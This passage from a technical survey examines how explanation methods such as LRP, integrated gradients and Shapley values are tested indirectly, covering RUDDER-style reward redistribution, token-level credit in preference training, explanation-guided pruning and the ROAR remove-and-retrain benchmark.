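| LRP-half | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LRP-prop | a / (a + b) | b / (a + b) |
| LRP-abs | \|a\| / (\|a\| + \|b\|) | \|b\| / (\|a\| + \|b\|) |

LRP-prop becomes unstable when a and b nearly cancel. With a = 2 and b = −1.9, the gate gets 20 times the product's relevance and the signal gets −19 times. LRP-abs avoids this by ignoring the signs.

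Arjona-Medina and colleagues also list the equal split, but they prefer another proportional rule. It rescales the gate and the signal themselves to between 0 and 1, then divides the relevance in proportion to the rescaled values. A gate at 0.9 and a signal at 0.3 after rescaling would get three quarters and one quarter of the relevance. The shares can't be negative, but a wide-open gate gets most of the relevance when the signal is weak.

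The case for LRP-all is that a gate only regulates the flow of information and isn't information itself. Arras and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. One way to explain a product is to find the nearest input at which it is zero and see what has to change to get there. A standard gate is a sigmoid, which approaches 0 but never reaches it, so only the signal can make the product zero, and the signal gets all the relevance. The argument is exact only for signals that the network doesn't squash. It also depends on the design of the cell, since a sigmoid signal could never be zero either.

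The forget gate creates a different problem, because LRP multiplies relevance by the gate's value at each step back through the cell. If the gate stays at 0.9, relevance fades as quickly as a reward does with eligibility traces, and hardly any of it reaches a key taken 47 steps earlier. This correctly describes a network that has nearly forgotten the key, but it doesn't help the agent.

Arras and colleagues therefore describe LSTMs that are easier to explain. They fix the forget gate at 1, so the cell never loses anything. They make the signal positive, so that contributions can't cancel, and they connect the current input only to the signal, so that no relevance reaches the input through a gate. Under LRP-all, each step's signal then gets a simple share of the relevance R that arrives at the cell at the end:

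Rₜ = R · iₜzₜ / Σₛ iₛzₛ

The denominator is the sum of everything that entered the cell during the episode. Arras and colleagues expect such a network to solve many of the same problems as a standard LSTM, although it may need more memory cells.

### Tests of the gate rules

Arras and colleagues first tested the rules on a standard LSTM that sorts film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The LSTM classified 46.3 per cent of the test sentences correctly. They ran a deletion test like the one on the newsgroup messages, removing up to five words from each of the 1,849 sentences with at least ten words.

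LRP-all was among the best methods at finding words that support the true class, level with occlusion and contextual decomposition, which separates one word's contribution inside the LSTM from that of the other words. Occlusion was best at finding words that count against the true class, though the test favours occlusion because both work by removing words. The other three LRP rules did barely better than random scores in either test.

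The second test used a toy task: adding or subtracting two numbers in a longer sequence. Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs for each operation, each with one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. For the addition task, the table gives the correlation between each number and its relevance score, and the share of total relevance assigned to the two numbers being added. The last column shows whether the method also worked on subtraction.

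| Method | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number | Share of relevance | Worked on subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.95% | yes |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.68% | yes |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.92% | no |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.82% | no |
| LRP-half | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54.09% | no |
| LRP-abs | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18.01% | no |
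| LRP-prop | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18.14% | no |

Subtraction is harder because the network has to store which number came first. Occlusion gave the two numbers only about a quarter of the relevance in this task.

Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018) also gave the gates no relevance in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*. According to Arras and colleagues, LRP was one of the two best methods in that paper's test on matching verbs to subjects.

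LRP-all looks like the right rule so far, although Arras and colleagues noticed that its results on the arithmetic tasks got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells. They suspect that such networks also use the gates to store the numbers, in which case LRP-all would miss part of the computation because it assigns no relevance to the gates.

Arras and colleagues' third test, on delayed rewards, is an example of this. An agent moves left or right along a line, where it can pick up a moneybag and coins. Coins count only if the agent already has the moneybag, and the agent gets all its points at the end. They trained an LSTM without forget or output gates to predict the return from recorded episodes, then used LRP to divide the prediction among the steps.

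LRP-all assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The network had learned to count coins in one memory cell, and the moneybag opened that cell's input gate. All of the moneybag's influence went through the gate, where LRP-all passes no relevance back. LRP-half and LRP-prop assigned relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it. A small part of the relevance stayed in the memory cell and was not assigned to any step.

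Suppose that three coins follow the moneybag and each adds 1 to the prediction. LRP-all gives each coin 1 and the moneybag 0. LRP-half gives each coin 0.5 and sends the other 1.5 back through the gate to the moneybag (ignoring any relevance that gets stuck). An agent would learn more from the second set of rewards, because the first doesn't reward fetching the moneybag. Neither set is optimal, because picking up the moneybag should earn the whole rise in the expected return at once, and a coin the agent was certain to collect should then earn nothing.

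So the rules that did little better than chance on film reviews are the ones that find the moneybag. Both experiments may be right, since the LSTMs had different designs and used their gates differently, but a rule's success on one network is weak evidence about how it will do on another. Arras and colleagues show the moneybag results for individual episodes and did not train an agent on the new rewards, so they inspected the explanations but did not evaluate them indirectly.

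### When the last state gives the answer away

A more serious problem can arise even if the explanation is perfectly faithful. If the only reward in a Markov process comes at the end, the last state has to record whatever earned it. In the key example, each state includes a flag that is 1 if the agent has the key, and the final reward is 10 times the flag.

A network that receives complete states can therefore predict the return perfectly by reading only the flag at step 10. LRP and integrated gradients would then give 10 to the last step and 0 to all the others. This explains the network correctly but is useless to the agent, because the reward was already at step 10. The late state accounts for the outcome, so the action that caused it gets no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away".

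An unfaithful explanation that assigned the 10 points to step 2 would help the agent far more. If we judged the two explanations by how quickly the agent learned, we would prefer the unfaithful one.

Prediction differences don't always have this problem. If the network uses the flag the same way at every step, its prediction rises to 10 as soon as the agent takes the key, and step 2 gets its credit. But a network can predict the final return just as well from something that appears only late, such as a chest opening at step 9, and its prediction would then jump at step 9. The penalty on early errors discourages this, but early predictions are hard to learn because so much can still happen in the episode.

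### Changing the network so that its explanation helps

Arjona-Medina and colleagues' solution is to change what the network receives. Instead of complete states, it gets the differences between successive states and actions. In an episode in which the agent takes the key, the flag changes only once:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Steps 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the flag | 0 | 1 | 0 |

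If the agent leaves the key, the change is 0 throughout. The input at step 10 is now the same whether the agent takes or leaves the key, so the network can't predict the return from that input alone. It has to store the event at step 2 until the end. A faithful explanation of this network has to credit step 2, because no other step contains the information.

The design of the memory matters as well. Without a forget gate, the content of a cell changes only when something new enters it:

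cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜzₜ

RUDDER's LSTM also has no output gate, so whatever the network stores affects its prediction immediately. Once it has learned to predict 10 at the last step from the memory of the key, it makes much the same prediction at step 2, because the memory is the same. The last prediction is the easiest to learn, and learning it improves the earlier ones too. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that, when learning began in their experiments, errors at the end of the sequence led the network to store important events at the beginning, while its predictions at early steps were still poor.

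Either of the missing gates, the forget gate or the output gate, could assign contributions to the wrong steps. Suppose taking the key adds 5 to the prediction through a memory cell whose forget gate stays at 0.9. The cell's share of the prediction would shrink from 5 to 4.5 and then to 4.05, so the agent would get −0.5 and −0.45 on steps where it did nothing wrong. An output gate could stay closed until step 10 and then open, which would move the whole contribution back to the end.

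These changes make a faithful explanation more useful by altering the network, not the explanation method. If the agent learns faster afterwards, this is not evidence that LRP or prediction differences have become more accurate.

For this remedy, Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume that the differences at different steps are statistically independent, so that no later change reveals an earlier one. Many games don't meet this condition. In the version with the door, the agent can open the door only if it has the key, so the change from closed to open implies that it took the key earlier. A network that computes 10d is then as accurate as one that computes 10kd. Integrated gradients would give the key no points in the first network and 5 in the second, and both explanations would be faithful. Prediction differences can still credit the key, provided the network has learned that episodes with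 the key end better on average.

The remedy is only partial on Atari games, because the network receives the current frame as well as the difference between two successive frames, and the current frame may show the outcome. Arjona-Medina and colleagues examined the games on which RUDDER did badly and found that most of the failures came from the LSTM. They attributed the failure on Double Dunk, a basketball game, to explaining away.

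## Comparing ways to redistribute rewards since RUDDER

An agent's score is evidence about its step rewards only if the rest of the agent stays the same when the rewards change. Since RUDDER, several groups have come close to meeting this condition by keeping the learning algorithm the same and changing the rule that spreads an episode's return over its steps.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sorts these rules into two classes. Methods in the first class, which includes RUDDER, explain a trained return predictor. Methods in the second class train a network to output a reward for every step, such that the rewards of an episode add up to its return. These outputs already are the step rewards, so the network doesn't need to be explained. If its rewards help an agent, that is evidence for the network and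 not for any explanation method. So only comparisons that include a RUDDER-like method can test explanations.

### Giving every step the same credit

The natural control is a rule that makes no attempt to find the important steps. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, supplied one. Their reward for an action a in a state s is

r(s, a) = average return of all past episodes in which the agent took action a in state s

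One method rescales returns so that the lowest seen so far becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It gives every step in an episode equal credit and doesn't need a prediction network.

Uniform redistribution is a stronger control than it sounds. In the game where a key at step 2 earns 10 points at the end, suppose the agent takes the key half the time. A single successful episode credits all ten steps equally. Over many episodes, though, taking the key averages 10 and leaving it averages 0, while a pointless jump at step 1 averages 5, the same as not jumping, so the differences between actions are correct. When the only reward arrives at the end and no step can occur twice in an episode, this average is the Monte Carlo estimate of the Q-value. Uniform redistribution therefore finds the key by averaging over many episodes, with the noise that RUDDER tries to avoid. Equal word weights in the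 document experiment did not benefit from such averaging, because each message's vector was computed from its own words alone.

A simulated robot hardly ever repeats a step exactly, so there are rarely several returns to average for the same step. Gangwani and colleagues instead store each step with the return of its own episode. The network that estimates Q-values then does the averaging, because it gives similar outputs for similar steps.

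Gangwani and colleagues tested uniform redistribution on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which robots learn to walk, hop or swim. The standard tasks give a reward at every step, but they withheld these rewards and gave their sum at the end of the episode. The learner was soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy and a Q-value network together from stored steps. With the delayed reward, it learned no useful behaviour. With uniform redistribution and the same settings, it learned faster than every competing method on all the tasks, over five random seeds. One competing method was a Transformer that learns step rewards by fitting them to the return.

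So a rule that doesn't identify which steps mattered beat a trained network, but this result needs caution for two reasons. First, Gangwani and colleagues took the Transformer's curves from its developers, who had not run three of the tasks, and the learners may have differed. Second, Gangwani and colleagues' rewards are never negative, and they don't divide them by the length of the episode, so an agent can collect more by lasting longer. This presumably helps in tasks where the episode ends when the robot falls over.

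A smaller experiment shows why crude credit can be good enough. The agent had 150 steps to cross a 50-by-50 grid, and its only reward depended on its final distance from the goal. After 15,000 episodes, the uniform rewards pointed in sensible directions along the diagonal from start to goal. They were still imprecise in the two far corners, but that did no harm because a good route never goes there. A direct test that scored the rewards on every square would count those errors.

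### Fitting step rewards to the return

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, start from ordinary least squares. A network r̂ outputs a reward for each state and action, and training minimises

(R − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))²

where R is the return of the episode. This assumes that the return really is a sum of rewards that each depend on one step. It is also expensive, since every update has to run the network on up to a thousand steps. Ren and colleagues therefore pick K steps at random, add up their predicted rewards and multiply the sum by T/K, where T is the length of the episode.

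The sampling also changes which rewards the network learns. Ren and colleagues prove that the average loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

T² · Var(r̂) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

Var(r̂) is the variance of the predicted rewards within the episode. Suppose the network assigns all 10 points to step 2 of the ten-step key game, and training samples five steps at a time. Half of the samples include step 2 and predict a return of 20, while the other half predict 0. Every sample is off by 10, so the average squared error is 100, even though the ten rewards add up to the right return. If the network had assigned 1 point to each step, every sample would predict 10 and the error would be zero. The penalty therefore favours spreading the reward across steps.

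If K equals T, the penalty disappears, leaving ordinary least squares. Ren and colleagues prove that uniform redistribution is the best solution if K is 1 and all episodes are equally long. Their default is K = 64 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps, which reduces the weight of the penalty to about 1.5 per cent of its value at K = 1.

Ren and colleagues used soft actor-critic on the same kind of robot tasks, with 30 runs per method. Randomized return decomposition generally learned faster than uniform redistribution and RUDDER, and it usually ended with a better policy than uniform redistribution. They also tried a version that estimates the penalty and subtracts it, so that the network fits the returns alone, but it did worse on most tasks. Perhaps smoother rewards suit an agent better than rewards that fit the returns more closely. Ren and colleagues also point out that the penalty makes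 training less noisy, and their experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

Later methods in this family mainly change where the step rewards come from. *Latent Reward* (2024), for example, uses a language model's prior knowledge of the task to measure performance along several human-readable dimensions, and treats the rest of the state as redundant. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses a statistical model in which similar inputs have correlated outputs. Neither method starts by explaining a trained return predictor.

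### Cutting an episode in two

The method that Lin and colleagues propose, Diaster, lies between the two classes. It trains a recurrent network to assign a reward to any stretch of an episode. Wherever one cuts the episode, the rewards of the two parts should add up to the return. The reward for step t is then

R_sub(steps 0 to t) − R_sub(steps 0 to t − 1)

This applies RUDDER's prediction difference to a network that has learned both to predict returns and to divide them.

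These differences depend on everything that happened before step t, so Diaster trains a second network to predict them from the current state and action alone. In effect, this network averages over the histories that lead to the same state. When Lin and colleagues left it out and gave the agent the raw differences, performance fell on all four robot tasks tested. RUDDER's theory permits rewards that depend on the past, but they evidently hinder a learner like soft actor-critic, which also estimates future rewards.

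Lin and colleagues compared Diaster with RUDDER, uniform redistribution and randomized return decomposition on seven robot tasks, with five seeds each. They report that RUDDER was "no match for Diaster" on any task. Diaster also learned faster than the other two methods on most tasks, but was slightly behind both at making a humanoid robot stand up.

RUDDER performed clearly worse than newer methods in two independent studies. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting returns over long episodes and to RUDDER's need for fresh episodes from the current policy, whereas their own method can reuse old ones. The tasks probably matter too. A running robot earns a small reward at each of a thousand steps, and RUDDER is least suited to this kind of task. If the robot moves at a steady speed, splitting the return evenly across the steps is close to correct. These results therefore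 provide little evidence about how the methods compare on games with keys and doors.

One advantage of the robot tasks for studying explanations is that the experimenters know the step rewards they withheld. Lin and colleagues used these rewards to evaluate Diaster directly. On four tasks, they plotted Diaster's rewards against how far the robot moved forward in that step, and the rewards rose almost steadily with the distance. The plots cover only their own method. Running the same check on all four methods would show whether more accurate rewards also train better agents.

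### Demonstrations and causal models

Random exploration rarely succeeds in a long task, so a return predictor has too few good episodes to learn from. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) starts from a few successful demonstrations instead. An LSTM would be a poor choice here because it learns from differences in return, and successful demonstrations alone provide none.

Align-RUDDER replaces the LSTM with multiple sequence alignment, a technique that biologists use to line up related sequences so that matching elements fall in the same column. The alignment gives a profile of what the demonstrations have in common, which Align-RUDDER uses to redistribute the reward. Patil and colleagues report that it outperformed its competitors on artificial tasks with delayed rewards and few demonstrations. In Minecraft, where mining a diamond requires a long series of subtasks, it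 succeeded, "though not frequently".

This is good evidence that redistribution works without a return predictor. Because no return predictor is involved, it is not evidence about explanations of one.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most redistributions are hard to interpret. Their method learns a causal model of how states and actions lead to the unobserved step rewards. They prove that both the causal structure and the reward function are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them under the theory's assumptions. They also report better results than earlier methods. But they use the causal model to help select a compact version of the state, and they train the policy on that version. The agent therefore gets different inputs as well as different rewards, so its higher score can't be credited to the rewards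 alone.

### One reward for a whole answer

The same problem arises when language models are trained on human preferences. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers and gives each complete answer a single score. The language model produced the answer token by token, and the score doesn't show which tokens contributed to it.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) proposes Attention Based Credit, which divides an answer's score among its tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights. If a four-token answer scores 2 and the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the tokens get 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.2. The reward model already computes these weights, so the method needs no extra network. The paper reports more efficient and stable learning than with the usual single reward.

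In one respect, preference training is a cleaner test of explanations than RUDDER. RUDDER's network may predict the return badly, but in preference training the reward model's output is the return that the agent has to maximise, so a faithful explanation of the model is also correct about the return.

However, attention weights are a doubtful explanation. A weight measures how much of a token's value vector enters an average, but the token's effect on the score also depends on the vector itself and on what the model does with it afterwards. The weights are also never negative, so a false statement in an otherwise good answer still earns a positive reward. *SCAR* (2025) calls the weights a heuristic proxy for importance and replaces them with Shapley values calculated for segments of text.

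Suppose an answer consists of a useful explanation and a false claim. The reward model gives 3 to the explanation alone, −1 to the claim alone, 2 to both together and 0 to an empty answer. Adding the explanation raises the score by 3 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is 3. Adding the claim lowers the score by 1 in either order, so its Shapley value is −1. These values are the rewards for the two parts, and they add up to the full answer's score of 2.

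The exact calculation requires scoring every combination of segments, which means 1,024 scores for ten segments and over a million for twenty. This is one reason to work with segments instead of single tokens. The reward model also has to score texts with pieces missing, although it was trained on complete answers, which raises the old problem of how to define a model's output when a feature is absent.

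*SCAR* also cites a study in which people marked the good and bad spans of an answer, and training on these marks gave better results than training on one overall reward. Putting the reward in the right place can therefore improve results. To find out how much of that improvement an explanation can provide, one would need a run that spreads the same score evenly over the tokens, unlike the usual baseline, which gives the whole score at the last token.

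### The watch repairer, with RUDDER as the baseline

Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, returned to the kind of problem that Arjona-Medina and colleagues used to introduce RUDDER. At the first step, the agent sees one of four brands of watch and decides whether to repair it. Its actions in the next 50 steps have no effect. During those steps, two kinds of transport trouble occur at random, one with a probability of 0.10 per step and a cost of 0.1, the other with a probability of 0.05 per step and a cost of 7. If the agent repaired the watch, it is sold at the end, and the agent receives the price minus the transport costs only then. If it didn't, it earns and pays nothing.

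The expected transport trouble costs 50 · 0.10 · 0.1 + 50 · 0.05 · 7 = 18, whatever the brand. The other figures differ:

| Brand | Sale price | Mean repair cost | Mean brand-related transport cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 28 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 31 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 59 | 24.5 | 18 | −1.5 |

The agent should repair only brands 1 and 2. The profit on a single watch has a standard deviation of about 11, nearly all of it from the expensive kind of trouble, so the right choice is hard to identify from a few returns. RUDDER should suit this task because its network can learn that each piece of trouble costs 7 and assign that cost to the step where the trouble happens.

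Selvakumar's version of RUDDER uses state differences and prediction differences, as the original does, and omits the same gates from its LSTM, which has 16 hidden units. The training loss gives the average error over all steps half the weight of the final error. A buffer holds up to 2,048 episodes. After the first 256 episodes, the LSTM trains on a batch of eight every 25 episodes. The agent learns a table of Q-values from the redistributed rewards.

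The competing method, VCBM, first tests which parts of the state the agent's actions can change. In all 20 runs, it correctly identified the flag for a repaired watch as the only such part. It then records the full return after each decision, separately for each brand, and prefers the action with the higher average.

Each run ended when 95 per cent of the last 750 decisions were right.

| Method | Mean episodes needed | Standard deviation | Range over 20 runs |
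|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 3,327 | 2,011 | 1,603–10,936 |
| VCBM | 1,532 | 1,428 | 1,196–7,757 |

RUDDER solved the task in every run but took about twice as many episodes on average. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

The cause of the difference is less clear. VCBM averages returns without dividing them. For the decision that matters, it takes the average over the episodes in which the agent made that decision, which is how Gangwani and colleagues calculate their uniform reward. VCBM adds the knowledge of which decision matters. The learners also differ, since VCBM has its own rule for exploring, and no run combines RUDDER's learner with uniform rewards.

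The timing of the VCBM runs also seems to result from the set-up. Nineteen of the 20 finished between episodes 1,196 and 1,221. VCBM tries both actions at random until it has seen each 60 times, which takes about 480 episodes for four brands. Correct decisions then have to fill most of the 750-episode window, so the earliest possible finish is near episode 1,200. RUDDER's network trained very little. If each update used one batch, it had received only about 120 updates by episode 3,327. More updates per episode might have lowered RUDDER's figure without changing its explanations.

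### Language-model agents with long tasks

Selvakumar's other experiment does have a uniform control. It uses AppWorld, a benchmark in which a language model completes tasks in simulated apps by writing code. The baseline, LOOP, runs the model several times on the same task. It subtracts the average return of the other attempts from each attempt's return and assigns the result to every token in that attempt. If two of four attempts succeed with a return of 1 and two fail with 0, each token in a successful attempt gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and each token in a failed attempt gets −2/3.

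VCBM multiplies this number by a weight for each token. It considers only the turns in which the agent changed something in an app, and compares the words of each turn's output with those of the final output. The six most similar turns get most of the weight. A fixed rule selects the turns and word overlap determines the weights, so the weights do not explain a trained model.

Both versions trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, for 200 rounds of 48 attempts. In the last round, LOOP succeeded in 17 attempts (35.4 per cent) and VCBM in 22 (45.8 per cent), a gap of about one standard error even if all attempts were independent. Part of the gap comes from the mix of tasks. Neither version solved any of the hardest tasks, and the published success rates imply that LOOP made eight attempts at them in that round and VCBM four. Giving the three difficulty levels equal weight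 corrects for this and yields 25.7 per cent for LOOP and 33.3 per cent for VCBM. On the easiest tasks, LOOP did better, with 58.3 per cent against 50.0 per cent.

Each version was run only once because the computing budget did not cover a second run, so Selvakumar presents the result as a demonstration rather than as confirmation.

As Selvakumar describes them, most other recent methods for such agents also learn or construct their step rewards. SPA-RL (2025) trains an estimator of how much progress each step makes. G2PO (2026), which was also tested on AppWorld, combines many attempts into one graph of states and looks for the transitions that bring the agent closer to success. Memory-R2 (2026) is for agents that write notes to themselves. Attempts diverge because their notes differ, so the method restarts several attempts from the same notes to compare them fairly. Counterfactual Shapley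 Credit Assignment (2026) calculates Shapley values within a causal model of the task.

### The gain over uniform credit

Two experiments vary how credit is assigned and keep nearly everything else fixed. Ren and colleagues tried sample sizes from K = 1 to K = 128 with the same reward network and learner. Since K = 1 amounts to uniform redistribution, this measures what learned step rewards add. Relatively large samples generally gave better agents. Going beyond the default of 64 made little difference except on HalfCheetah, where episodes are especially long because they don't end early if the robot falls.

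Lin and colleagues varied the number of cuts in an episode on four tasks. With no cuts, their network only learns to predict the return, and the agent's rewards are the differences between the network's consecutive predictions. With a cut after every step, the method becomes least squares on single steps. Neither version learned acceptably, and one or five cuts worked best. The version without cuts is the closest these studies come to testing RUDDER's approach with a modern learner. But it lacks the penalty on early errors that RUDDER's LSTM has, so training did little to make its predictions sensible before the end of the episode. It may have failed because of these predictions rather than the method used to explain them.

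On simulated robots, learned step rewards usually beat uniform credit. The main comparisons are learning curves, and Ren, Lin and their colleagues describe the lead in words, so there is no single figure for its size. In the AppWorld experiment, the lead was 7.6 percentage points after the correction for difficulty, but that figure comes from one run per method and a hand-written rule. These comparisons don't establish that explaining a trained predictor works better than uniform credit. RUDDER, the main representative of that approach, trailed the methods that learn step rewards, but on tasks where there was little for it to find. None of these experiments changed only the explanation method while keeping the predictor and the learner fixed, so it is still open whether a more faithful explanation of the same predictor would train a better agent.

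## Pruning, retraining, teaching and question answering as tests of explanations

Pruning means removing parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster. To test explanations this way, researchers can take one trained network and change only the method that ranks its parts. The work on step rewards lacks such a comparison. In 2019, Samek and Müller suggested pruning as an indirect evaluation, along with training a student model to copy a teacher. Later that year, they and others tried pruning.

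### Removing the units with the least relevance

LRP computes a relevance score for every hidden unit of a network on its way back to the input. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, used these scores to shrink image classifiers. They showed the network some reference images and passed relevance back from the output for the true class. They then added up the relevance that reached each filter, deleted the 5 per cent of filters with the lowest totals, and repeated the process. Each image started with a relevance of 1 at the output instead of the class score, so images the network was unsure about counted as much as the rest. Their version of LRP follows only positive contributions:

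Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁺] · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the output of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to unit j in the next layer, and the plus sign turns negative values into 0.

They compared LRP with three other ways to rank filters: by the size of their weights, their gradients, and a Taylor approximation of how much the loss would change without the filter. In the first experiment, they fine-tuned the network (trained it further) after each round of pruning. The table gives some of the resulting test accuracies in per cent.

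| Network and dataset | Filters removed | Unpruned | LRP | Taylor | Gradient | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.28 | 85.38 | 80.26 | 78.71 | 80.17 |
| ResNet-50, Event 8 | 55% | 96.17 | 94.22 | 87.55 | 86.38 | 88.27 |
| ResNet-50, Cats & Dogs | 60% | 98.42 | 98.03 | 96.33 | 93.13 | 97.02 |
| VGG-16, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.59 | 83.99 | 83.00 | 82.72 | 82.07 |
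| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.04 | 93.42 | 93.29 | 93.05 | 93.36 |

LRP leads in every row, by a clear margin on ResNet-50 and a small one on VGG-16. On CIFAR-10, all four pruned networks beat the original and are within 0.4 points of each other, so this comparison provides almost no evidence about the rankings.

The comparison holds the number of deleted filters fixed, but some filters require more computation than others. LRP tends to delete filters near the output, while the Taylor and gradient criteria delete more of them near the input. On Scene 15, the VGG-16 network pruned by LRP needs 6.94 billion multiply-add operations per image, and the one pruned by the Taylor criterion needs 4.66 billion. The LRP-pruned network therefore leads by one percentage point but uses about 49 per cent more computation. A comparison between networks that use equal computation might give a different result.

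Fine-tuning also weakens the test, because retraining can restore the network's performance whichever filters were removed. Yeom and colleagues attribute the similar results of the criteria to this. In a second experiment, without fine-tuning, they picked three ImageNet classes at random, ranked the filters using ten images per class, and averaged the results over 20 such selections. At the pruning rates where the gap was widest, LRP was 61.8 points ahead of the Taylor criterion on ResNet-18 and 51.8 points ahead on ResNet-50, but only 9.6 points ahead on VGG-16. However, pruning without fine-tuning is simply a deletion test on hidden units that starts with the least relevant ones, so the version that separates the methods best is hardly an indirect evaluation.

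The first of the three premises behind the inference from a task score to a good explanation is the weakest in pruning, because pruning doesn't require knowing what the network uses. It only requires finding units the network doesn't need, and there may be many ways to choose them. If two filters detect the same thing, both can have high relevance even though pruning could remove either one.

Yeom and colleagues trained small networks with 3,000 hidden units to classify points in a plane, then removed 1,000 units. Pruning by LRP and by weight size both preserved the boundary between the classes well. But the first 250 units that each criterion would remove overlapped by only 0.2, 3.3 and 9.8 per cent on the three datasets, while two random selections of 250 units would overlap by 8.3 per cent on average. So two rankings that agree about as little as random ones, or even less, can both produce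 a good pruned network. The main comparisons don't include a random ranking, which would be the obvious control.

LRP has a practical advantage when data are scarce. With ten reference points per class, 93 to 94 per cent of LRP's 250 highest-ranked units stayed the same when the random sample changed, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the Taylor criterion.

### Deleting the important pixels and training again

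*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) addresses a flaw in the ordinary deletion test. An image with most of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything the network saw in training, so accuracy may fall because the input is unfamiliar, even if nothing important is missing. To demonstrate this, Hooker and colleagues deleted 90 per cent of the pixels of ImageNet photographs at random. A network trained on intact photographs classified 76.68 per cent of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5 per cent of the damaged ones. A new network trained on damaged photographs reached 63.53 per cent, which shows that most of the information was still there.

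Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute an explanation for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training set, five times over.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation.

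Only the choice of deleted pixels changes, while the network design, the training procedure and the number of deleted pixels stay the same. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 explanation methods this way on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. They added two controls that don't use the trained network, a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which marks edges.

They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and deletes the others. The table compares two cases on ImageNet in which the new network receives only a tenth of each image. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals on their way back. Two other methods compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

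| Ranking | Accuracy on the top tenth (%) | Accuracy on the bottom tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Sobel filter | 65.79 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.03 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.25 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 53.38 | 10.41 |

The right-hand column shows the ROAR result after 90 per cent of the pixels are removed. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking, since the new network was more accurate after losing their "important" pixels than after losing randomly ranked ones. The same happened on the other two datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than the random ranking.

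Part of this result comes from the way the pixels were ranked. Gradients and integrated gradients can be negative, and strongly negative pixels are ranked last and so deleted last, although they may matter to the network as much as strongly positive ones. The table is consistent with this explanation: for all three methods, the bottom tenth of pixels is almost as informative as the top tenth, and both are more informative than a random tenth. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, which moved strongly negative pixels to the top, all three methods did slightly better than random. (The squared gradient is the sensitivity analysis used in the document experiment.) This is still a poor result for methods that have access to the trained network, but it is much less serious than doing worse than random.

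Methods also rank differently when pixels are kept than when they are deleted. SmoothGrad-Squared is one of the best methods in the deletion test, but the tenth of pixels it ranks highest is no more informative than a random tenth. Hooker and colleagues noticed that it and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered over the image. This probably explains the reversal. Neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so a compact patch contains less information than the same number of scattered pixels. But if scattered pixels are deleted, a new network can estimate them from their neighbours, whereas it can't recover a whole object.

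Later work confirmed that the layout of the deleted pixels matters. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on the small images of CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, accuracy didn't fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed. Four other methods did much better, and the best two, which led narrowly, produced smooth maps. InputIBA, the paper's own method, caught up with those two when its maps were smoothed. The improvement can't come from new information about how the network decides, because smoothing a finished map adds none. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related metric, ROAD.

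The pattern of deleted pixels might also reveal the class, because it comes from an explanation of the first network, which had learned the classes, and the second network can see where the grey pixels are. If explanations of "dog" tend to leave a dog-shaped hole, the second network can learn to recognise the hole. This label leakage would make a good explanation look worse, because it would keep accuracy high when accuracy ought to fall. The effect is unlikely to be large for every method, since accuracy fell to 11 per cent when SmoothGrad-Squared was used to choose the pixels to delete.

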